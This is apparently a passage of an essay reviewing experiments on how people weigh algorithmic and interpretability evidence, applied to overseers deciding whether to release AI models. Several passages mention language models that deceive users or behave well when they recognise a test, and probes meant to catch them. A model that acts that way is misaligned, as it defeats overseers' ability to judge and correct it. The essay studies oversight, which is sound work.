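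People gave an adviser with no reputation only slightly more weight than one with a bad reputation. New interpretability tools will often have no reputation, because few people outside the field have heard of them. A good reputation helps more, and could change a release decision. Suppose a tool that never errs flags a model, and the overseer had put the chance of a problem at 5%. If the overseer gives the flag a weight of 0.37, the estimate rises to 40% and the overseer releases the model. With a weight of 0.48, it rises to just over 50% and the overseer blocks the release. Both weights are less than half of the 1.0 that a perfect finding deserves.

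The same analysis found that the adviser's perceived quality predicted how much weight people gave the advice, independently of other factors, but that the advice's actual accuracy did not. The evidence on accuracy is weak because information on it was available for only 35% of the results, so the researchers left it out of the combined statistical model. Still, people can respond to accuracy only if they can detect it, and most participants in these experiments saw little more than a number and a short description of its source.

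Overseers often can't check an interpretability finding, so they may judge it mainly by what they have heard about the method. They could then trust an incorrect finding from a famous laboratory over a correct one from an obscure tool. Building a tool's reputation is worthwhile only if that reputation reflects the tool's accuracy.

### Measurement or judgment call

People also give advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions, possibly because they feel less sure of their own answers. When people in the same 129 datasets had no indication of whether the adviser was good or bad, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on objective questions, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services.

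Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence comes from four online lab experiments with more than 1,400 people in total and two online field tests with more than 56,000. They attribute the effect to a mistaken belief that algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require. Their finding suggests that overseers may not make better use of interpretability evidence if they see a release as a judgment call.

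The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The weights of 0.35 and 0.55 show how much advice people take on each kind of task, without separating human advisers from algorithms. Castelo and his co-authors studied how willing people are to use an algorithm for a task that people usually do. When a question seems subjective, people may want more advice but prefer to get it from another person.

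How subjective a task seems depends partly on how it is presented. Castelo and colleagues found that making a task seem more objective led people to trust and use algorithms more. In one of their tests, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented choosing a date as a matter of quantifiable data.

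Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, so subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. People's beliefs about the algorithm's ability may matter more. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labelled as human or AI, and told everyone it was 80% accurate. On three tasks, such as dating a painting to an art period, most participants thought AI would do better than the average person, and they changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as AI. On the fourth, detecting sarcasm, 80% thought people would do better, and the human label had more effect.

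Once people had decided to change an answer, they used human and AI advice in much the same way. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use advice, and then how much to change their answer. If overseers do the same, an overseer who doubts that a probe can detect lying may ignore its finding at the first step, even when told how accurate the probe is.

Much more evidence supports the role of perceived ability. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances.

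When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. The preference for AI also varied widely. Even when both conditions held, the range in which the researchers expected 80% of true effects to fall included some preference for humans.

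In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, neither how analytical nor how emotional a task was significantly predicted a preference for AI. This is another reason to doubt that making a task sound technical will be enough. The included articles run only to 2022, so they mostly predate the public's experience with chatbots.

Release decisions seem to meet the second condition, since an AI model has no personal circumstances to consider. But developers who have spent months on a model may well see it as a special case that a standard tool can't assess. Dietvorst's participants likewise thought people were better than a statistical model at spotting exceptional students. The first condition is a bigger obstacle, because an overseer may not believe that a program can judge a model's honesty better than an experienced reviewer can. The meta-analysis also found that people's preference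 for AI was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour, so overseers who speak highly of interpretability may not act on it.

Overseers deciding whether to release a model must estimate how likely it is to deceive its users and decide how much risk the company should accept. The first is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it precisely, while the second is a question about values. If overseers treat the whole decision as a judgment call, they may prefer their colleagues' opinions to the probe's result even on the factual question.

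On questions of value, people also look for advisers who share their reasons, but a probe's score comes without reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose between three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The largest share, 40%, chose an adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured.

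Before overseers discuss whether to release a model, they could use the interpretability evidence to write down how likely they think it is to be deceptive. This might help by presenting the factual question as a measurement, since people are more willing to listen to an algorithm about measurements. But people also tend to take less advice of any kind on objective questions, and no experiment here shows which effect would be stronger for a release decision.

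Overseers would probably resist the tool more if it made the decision than if it only gave advice. When Park's participants considered new tasks, 12% wanted none of the advisers if the AI would only be consulted, but 38% wanted none if it would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical and about personal matters, but they suggest that overseers who welcome a probe's score as advice might object to a rule that automatically blocks a release when the score is too high.

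### Recent measurements

People now have far more experience with AI than most participants in these studies had. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager who makes forecasts, such as how many organisations will apply for a grant. The researchers set all the numbers in advance and labelled the advice as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

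Fitting one weight to all the answers for each source gave 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for both personal AI and the human expert. Calculating each participant's average weight and then averaging across participants put enterprise AI lowest, at 0.38, with personal AI at 0.41 and the human expert at 0.44. The first method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the participant's initial answer. The estimates were also imprecise, and everyone saw the sources in the same order with different tasks. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that people now favour AI advice over human advice, or the reverse.

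The study shows more clearly that people may not look at advice if it takes effort to get. In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Some of the difference came from failed attempts, and the tasks changed along with the codes. But 20 of the 69 participants obtained the advice in none of the ten rounds. An overseer who has to request an interpretability report, or search for it in a long appendix, may give it a weight of zero without forming an opinion of it.

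Liu and Sinchaisri also work out what an adviser should do if it expects people to discount its advice. In the simplest case, with no second adviser, rearranging the formula for the weight of advice shows that an adviser who wants to bring somebody to a target estimate should recommend

starting estimate + (target − starting estimate) / weight.

Suppose an interpretability team thinks a model is 30% likely to be deceptive, while the overseer starts at 10% and gives the team's advice a weight of 0.4. The team would have to report 60% for the overseer to end up at 30%, so discounting gives even a well-meaning team a reason to exaggerate. This calculation assumes that the overseer doesn't notice the exaggeration. An overseer who noticed would have good reason to discount the team's next report, even if it was perfectly accurate.

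## Radiologists who saw an AI system's assessment

Most people in the experiments so far were guessing at things they knew little about, whereas radiologists read X-rays for a living. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists the output of an AI system that was better at the task than most of them.

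The X-rays came from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have various chest abnormalities, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always had the X-ray, and sometimes also had the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but wasn't given clinical histories, so the radiologists could have information it lacked. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

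Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They measured how reliably a person or system gave higher probabilities to patients with an abnormality than to patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's output and a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88.

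Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18.3%, but on average it brought their answers no closer to the specialists' verdicts. Seeing clinical histories brought them 4.0% closer. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data using 15 kinds of finding instead of the two broad ones in the main analysis. Accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI's help.

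These averages combine gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain the losses, because someone who moves only part of the way towards good evidence still gains a little.

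### Comparing the radiologists with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To update the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the new evidence is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Agarwal and colleagues then attach a weight to each part:

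log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. If b is smaller than d, the person underweights the AI relative to their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect.

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI. They had 33 radiologists read every case four times, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

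To measure how much the AI's output added to what the radiologist already knew, the researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from both the AI's output and the radiologist's own probabilities. They also calculated how much the output would add if it shared no information with the radiologist's reading, and checked which of the two figures better explained the radiologists' final answers.

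The figure that ignored the overlap fitted much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and treated its output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 1.8. The overseer in the earlier example used Bayes' rule and raised their estimate from 5% to 32% after seeing a flag. With the radiologists' weights, the estimate would rise to only 12%. For the tool that wrongly flags just 1% of safe models, those weights would give 19% instead of 83%.

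Overseers may not use the same weights as the radiologists, whose weights may partly reflect doubts about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken picture of the AI. The radiologists had seen its accuracy figures but may not have believed that they applied to the cases in front of them.

A follow-up study, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), suggests that the formula doesn't describe everybody. In it, 377 people in the United States judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. After each estimate, participants saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, and the participants' first answers were right 61% of the time. Using the same formula, the study again found a lower weight on the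 AI (0.51) than on people's own estimates (0.78).

But a simpler rule fitted the average answers much better: people ignore a verdict they already agree with, and otherwise move 56% of the way from their estimate to 50%. By this rule, an overseer who sees a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, and then learns that it is "more likely unsafe", would move to 30%. Bayes' rule would justify moving to only 13%, given how fallible this AI was. However, the simpler rule never takes anyone past 50%, and evidence from a far more accurate tool might justify going further. The experiment didn't test such a tool, but the result is a reason for interpretability teams to tell overseers how strong a finding is, as well as whether it suggests that the model is safe or unsafe.

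### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a shadow on a patient's X-ray and thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has the abnormality. The AI's probability is also 50%. Taken alone, the AI's output raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. The radiologist's conclusion should depend on what the AI picked up.

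| What the AI picked up | Correct probability | If she ignores the overlap | If she also gives the AI a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the same shadow | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| The shadow and a further sign that doubles the odds | 67% | 90% | 64% |
| Something unrelated to the shadow | 90% | 90% | 64% |

Ignoring the overlap makes the radiologist overreact to the AI's assessment, while underweighting the AI makes her underreact. If the AI detected only the shadow, she counts it twice and becomes too confident. If it also detected another sign, the two errors nearly cancel and she is about right by luck. If it detected something she couldn't see, she reacts far too little. Interpretability researchers hope their tools will give overseers this last kind of evidence.

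Correcting only one of the errors could therefore backfire. If a course persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI fully, her estimate would be 90% in every row, which is right only in the last one.

Ignoring the overlap can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's probability is 30% instead. That is well above the usual 10%, so on its own it is evidence of an abnormality. But the AI would normally give a higher probability to an X-ray with such a suspicious shadow, so a radiologist who has already seen the shadow should find 30% reassuring. Perhaps only 40% of patients like this one have the abnormality. A radiologist who gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and ignored the overlap would move up from 50% to 59%.

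Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's output moved them 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4%, the direction was right but the AI's evidence looked stronger than it was, and they moved 0.032 further away. In the remaining 25.1%, the direction was right and the evidence didn't look too strong, and they moved 0.095 closer.

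An overseer could make the same mistake after reading a model's answers to a set of test questions. If a program scores those answers as honest, the score tells the overseer little new. A probe of the model's activations could add much more. The two results may look alike in a summary, so an interpretability report should state which of its evidence was also used in the other tests.

### Using the same weight every time

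The radiologists had clinical histories that the AI lacked. People should rely on an algorithm less when they have important information that it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weight whether or not they have valuable extra information. This raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

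A shop manager might expect to sell 140 umbrellas when an algorithm predicts 100. If she knows about a local festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, 140 may be right. If she knows nothing extra, her figure is just a worse guess, and 100 is right. If she always splits the difference, she gets 120 and is wrong by 20 both times, when she should have ignored the algorithm in the first case and adopted its prediction in the second.

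A constant weight has to be a compromise between cases like these, so it is too low when the algorithm should get the most weight. For an overseer, one such case is a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. A probe may then be the best evidence available, but an overseer who is used to giving probes a weight of 0.3, because reading the answers usually works well enough, will give this one 0.3 too. The manager can at least check whether she knows about a festival, but the overseer can't tell from good answers alone that this case is unusual.

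Balakrishnan and her co-authors also found that showing people which information the algorithm uses cut prediction errors by 25%, even though the algorithm itself remained a black box. In another experiment, errors fell by 34% when they steered people away from averaging and towards using their extra information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction.

An overseer could do something similar by starting from the tool's estimate and changing it only for reasons the tool couldn't have taken into account. This should also prevent the overseer from double counting evidence the tool had already used. But it makes the tool's estimate the default, so it would be a bad procedure for an unreliable tool.

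### Authority and confidence

Overseers also hold power over other people's work, unlike most participants in advice experiments. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people take less advice. In the study, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten recently. Afterward, they saw answers that supposedly came from another participant and could revise their own.

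The advice was the correct value of each jar, rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about having power gave it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. The first group's initial estimates were no more accurate than the others', but its members were more confident in their estimates, which explained part of the difference in weight.

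In another experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received other students' real estimates as advice. Students who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it. The first group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the second group's by $8,748, although that difference could be due to chance. There was stronger evidence that the first group used advice less well. Its errors were $1,542 larger than if its members had averaged their estimates with the advice, compared with $498 for the second group.

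Writing about power for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having it. But in a survey of 208 professionals, colleagues said that those who reported having more power at work took slightly less advice. None of the studies involved a yes-or-no decision. The researchers suggest that the effect might disappear if people saw the advice before forming their own view, but they didn't test this.

Martin found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, though the link was weaker in some checks. If authority makes overseers more confident without making them more accurate, they may use interpretability evidence less well than equally skilled colleagues with less authority.

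### From a diagnosis to a release decision

Radiologists in ordinary practice see many cases and sometimes learn whether they were right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. When the tool flagged a clot, it displayed an alert with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second.

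The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have become used to deferring to it. The researchers can't yet tell which. The change was also uneven, since some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags after years of use.

An overseer has far fewer chances to learn than a radiologist. A radiologist who reads five scans a month, the lower end of the average workload in that hospital system, reads 60 a year. An overseer who reviewed six models a year would need ten years to see as many, and the interpretability tools would probably have changed several times by then. Follow-up scans can help settle whether a patient had a clot, but an overseer may never find out whether a model that passed review was deceptive.

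The shortage of cases also rules out the solution that Agarwal and colleagues propose for radiology. They calculate that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. They worked out which cases should go where using hundreds of patients for whom they had a specialist's verdict. No comparable collection of release decisions exists, and few companies would let a probe alone make the decision.

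A radiologist also usually makes a diagnosis alone, while a group may decide whether to release a model. One member of a group might take seriously a finding that the others dismiss. But a group can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three committee members each think a model is 20% likely to be unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. They all read the same set of clean test results, which should divide those odds by 3 and leave the risk at 8%. Each member then tells the others that the model looks fine. If they treat these as three separate pieces of evidence, they will divide the odds by 27 and put the risk at 0.9%.

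Now a probe correctly flags the model, and the committee accepts that the flag should multiply the odds that it is unsafe by 9. If the members had counted the test results once, they would now think the model was 43% likely to be unsafe. Because they counted them three times, they think it is only 8% likely, even though they gave the probe's finding its full weight.

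## Testers who rated faulty image classifiers for sale

An overseer has to approve a model or hold it back, but most people in the experiments so far only had to revise an estimate. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) came closer to a deployment decision by asking people whether a company should sell an AI model.

Fifty-four people recruited through a university mailing list each played a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four breeds of dog at a time, each with the model's label and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and chose a reason from a list or wrote their own.

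### A classifier that relied on backgrounds

The researchers created one of the faulty models by giving each breed its own background in the training photographs. Every Chihuahua appeared against a blue sky, for example, and every Great Pyrenees against snow. A model can label such photographs correctly by recognising snow, without learning what a Great Pyrenees looks like. It would then probably fail on a customer's photograph of a Great Pyrenees on a sofa. The testers saw photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, so the model's labels gave little sign of the fault.

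The researchers checked that this procedure works on a simpler model that told birds from dogs. They put all the birds against sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. When they showed the model backgrounds without animals, it still gave the matching answer 97% of the time.

Next, they compared the model's saliency maps with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. On their measure of similarity, identical images score 1 and a random map scored almost 0. The testers saw three types of map:

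- Gradient maps show how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the model's score for a label. They scored 0.62.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph. It scored 0.63.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the photograph. It scored 0.70.

All three scored between 0.83 and 0.85 against a less strict ideal, which allowed some parts of the background to matter more than others. The maps were therefore broadly correct, though not perfect, evidence of a serious fault. However, these scores come from the birds-and-dogs model, while the testers rated a dog-breed classifier.

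### What the testers decided

| Type of map | Sound model: median rating (mean) | Background-reliant model: median rating (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the typical tester leaned towards selling the sound model and against selling the background-reliant one, but opinions on the background-reliant model varied widely, and some testers recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, testers didn't distinguish between the two models, and the background-reliant one had a slightly higher average rating. Yet Integrated Gradients had done at least as well as the other two methods when checked against the ideal map. Testers may have found its maps harder to read.

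The testers noticed that something was wrong with the background-reliant model. For every type of map, most explained their rating by saying that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. The median rating with Integrated Gradients was still neutral.

Testers were much harder on models that made visible mistakes. The researchers trained one model on random labels and reset the last layer of another to random values. They also showed testers the sound model's predictions for breeds it had never seen in training. Testers rejected all three, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the model trained on random labels. Their main reason was the models' wrong labels, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

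### Judging a model by its outputs first

Checking the labels first is sensible, because a wrong label is easy to see and may be reason enough to reject a model. Four correct labels are excellent evidence that a model isn't guessing, since a model that guessed among ten breeds would get all four photographs right only once in 10,000 tries. But a model that relies on the background gets these photographs right about as often as a sound one, so correct labels give a tester almost no reason to think a model is one rather than the other, and only the maps could help to tell them apart.

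An overseer faces the same problem with a language model that can recognise a test. If the overseer takes the model's good answers as strong evidence of honesty, a correct warning from a probe will have to overcome that unjustified confidence.

When labels were wrong, people may have paid more attention to the maps than the study's results suggest. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one reviewer noted that testers could apparently pick only one reason for their rating. Someone who noticed both a wrong label and a strange map would probably have picked the label, which is more obvious. Another reviewer thought the result largely confirmed what was already known, citing work by Lai and Tan in which people relied on a model's predictions and ignored its explanations.

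Most people can also tell whether a photograph shows a Chihuahua. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether testers would rely on the labels in a subject they knew nothing about. Overseers can easily judge some of a language model's answers, such as a polite refusal to help with a crime, but not a long piece of original research. Overseers may rely less on outputs when they can't tell good ones from bad.

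### Looking for an unknown fault

The 2020 study had no group that rated the models without maps. Three of its four authors included such a group in a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). In the follow-up, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, using the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a model before.

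A spurious signal is a feature of the training data that appears with the correct label but has no meaningful connection to it, such as snow in every photo of a Great Pyrenees. The researchers used three: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made it switch to the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

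The researchers warned one group of participants about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a label depends on a concept the user defines with example images. A third set saw training images ranked by their influence on a prediction, and a comparison group saw only the predictions.

| What people saw (median ratings) | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
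|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Without the warning, every type of explanation lowered that rating to 3, which is still not a rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV results rejected the faulty model. The ranked training images led to a 3 in every case, so they seem to have made people warier of all models without helping them identify the faulty one.

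TCAV may have worked best because it gives a score for a specific concept. A tester who suspects that the model relies on text tags can check the score for text tags, whereas a tester with a saliency map has to work out what the bright patches mean. But someone has to think of testing for tags first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary concepts, the scores for faulty and sound models looked similar. A probe for deception has the same limitation, because a team builds one only if it already suspects that models may deceive.

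The evidence was partly at fault, because none of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The follow-up is therefore a weaker test of how people treat correct findings than the 2020 study.

### Neglect, partial weight or reasonable doubt

With Integrated Gradients, the 2020 testers rated the background-reliant model about as highly as the sound one. That is the result to expect if they ignored the maps completely, since the faulty model's labels looked fine. With the other two types of map, they rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on average. Some of that drop could have come from the photographs themselves, because a Chihuahua floating in a blue sky looks odd with or without a map. But the follow-up suggests that explanations do lower ratings, so "ignored" is too strong for most of these results.

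The ratings fit better with the idea that people gave the evidence partial weight. In the follow-up, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, and a model that relies on a text tag to recognise dogs deserves a 1. If the steps on the scale are equal, lowering the rating from 4 to 3 gives the evidence a weight of one third, and lowering it to 2 gives it a weight of two thirds. One third is close to 0.39, the average weight people give to advice in judge-advisor experiments, although medians from a five-point scale allow only a rough comparison.

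When testers give the evidence only partial weight, whether a faulty model is released depends on the company's rule. A company that held back any model with a median rating of 2 or lower would have stopped the background-reliant model if its testers had used Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but would have sold it if they had used Integrated Gradients.

The testers may also have had good reasons for doubt. Their instructions said that the map showed which parts of the image the model had relied on, but a careful tester might ask how often such maps mislead. In the follow-up, they often did. When a dog-breed classifier relied on a text tag, its SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. When a classifier without this fault was given images with the same tag, the similarity was still 0.73, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a fault. The maps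 in the 2020 study may have been more informative because they concerned whole backgrounds, but anyone who had used saliency maps had some reason to be cautious.

A tester could also believe the map but doubt that the fault mattered. Someone who expected customers to photograph their dogs in similar places might sell the model anyway. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper didn't thoroughly discuss what testers knew about machine learning or the training photographs. Both kinds of knowledge affect how much a highlighted background should worry a tester.

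The researchers didn't report asking testers how accurate they thought the maps were, so we can't tell from the data whether testers had these doubts or believed the maps but didn't act on them. The testers also had nothing at stake, and the classifiers were far simpler than today's language models. A dog-breed classifier only has to identify breeds, and relying on snow clearly makes it worse at that. A feature linked to deception in a general-purpose model could mean several things, some of them harmless, so an overseer would have more room for doubt than these testers did.

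### When people did reject the model

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 study with new human testers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a version with software agents in place of people. An agent could detect the bug from the model's predictions alone, while agents given saliency maps were right only 50 to 65% of the time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the follow-up's pessimism. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown spurious signals, and concludes that some may. However, it does not evaluate what people decide after seeing the explanations.

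An older experiment had a more encouraging result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

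The model got two of those ten predictions wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students could therefore see the fault in the outputs, and the explanations showed them its cause. Adebayo's testers, by contrast, had to reject a model whose outputs looked fine. The students also answered the same questions twice with no comparison group, so some may have become suspicious just from looking again.

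An interpretability team could try giving overseers the same combination. If a map suggests that a classifier relies on snow, the team can paste a Chihuahua onto a snowy background and check whether the model labels it a Great Pyrenees. With a language model, the team would have to find a situation that produces a deceptive answer of the kind they suspect, which may be impossible if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

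People can also fail earlier, by not recognizing that a finding describes a fault. Müller and Klausing asked 59 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger (*When more precision is worse*, 2026). To explain each judgment, the researchers showed five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, that suggested the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An introductory video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on new images.

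Participants rated the AI 55.0 out of 100 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the repeated ones. When the AI seemed to overlook how far the person was from the tracks, participants even rated it higher for repeating the background. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because they judged whether each feature mattered to the danger rather than how the AI used it.

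These participants were novices, and spotting a pattern across five images is harder than reading a map. Still, a general warning at the start wasn't enough to make them count the repeated background against the AI. An overseer could respond the same way to an interpretability report that lists a model's most active features, unless the report also explains which features shouldn't be there and what could go wrong because of them.

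## Machine-learning users given an explanation that pointed to the answer

Real saliency maps are often misleading, so testers who doubt one may be right. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) addressed this problem with an oracle explanation, an artificial map built to point to the right answer. No other experiment seems to come as close to testing what people do with perfect evidence about a model.

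The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. Participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains in photographs. The researchers had trained one model on correctly labelled photographs. In the other model's training data, every photograph labelled as showing a bus or train actually showed a car, van or truck, so that model became a car detector.

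Participants studied 32 example photographs with both models' predictions, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model a company should deploy at a station, given whether the company cared more about false alarms or missed vehicles. In each of the other 12, they saw a new photograph and judged which model was more likely to classify it correctly.

Seven groups of about six people took part. One saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad maps, maps from another common method called GradCAM, or oracle maps. Some groups saw the maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too.

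### How the oracle gave away the answer

If a model detected a bus or train, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the photograph contained no vehicle. If the model detected neither, its map highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, both maps highlighted the same object, but the more confident model's map was brighter.

Suppose a photograph shows a car next to a bench. The car detector wrongly reports a bus or train, so its map highlights the car. The better model's map highlights the bench. According to Im and colleagues, the difference between the two maps always indicates the correct answer, so anyone who knows the rules can see which model is right.

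The highlights came from these rules, not from an analysis of the models' internals, so the oracle wasn't real interpretability evidence. It was meant to show roughly how much a saliency map could help at best.

### What happened to accuracy

Participants also did a second task, in which they predicted whether a model would change its answer when part of a photograph was blurred.

| Explanation | When people saw it | Correct answers about which model was better | Correct predictions about blurring |
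|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

People who saw the oracle throughout chose the right model 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without explanations. If the oracle had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.249). None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on either task.

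But the study was too small to show that the oracle was useless. The two percentages are 68 and 61 right answers out of 90. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −5 to +21 percentage points, so the oracle could have done slight harm or prevented almost two thirds of people's mistakes. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it assumes the 90 answers in each group were independent. They came from only six people, and someone who misread one map would probably misread others.

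A study would need about 520 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size at the usual 5% threshold, which means about 35 people even if their answers were independent. SmoothGrad maps produced both the best and the worst scores for choosing between models, which also shows how unreliable such small groups are.

The study is evidence against the idea that people will automatically make good use of an explanation that contains the answer. Someone who knew the oracle's rules could have answered all 12 questions about individual photographs correctly. If everyone in the group had done so, even six people would have been enough to show a clear benefit.

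### Describing a fault and choosing a model

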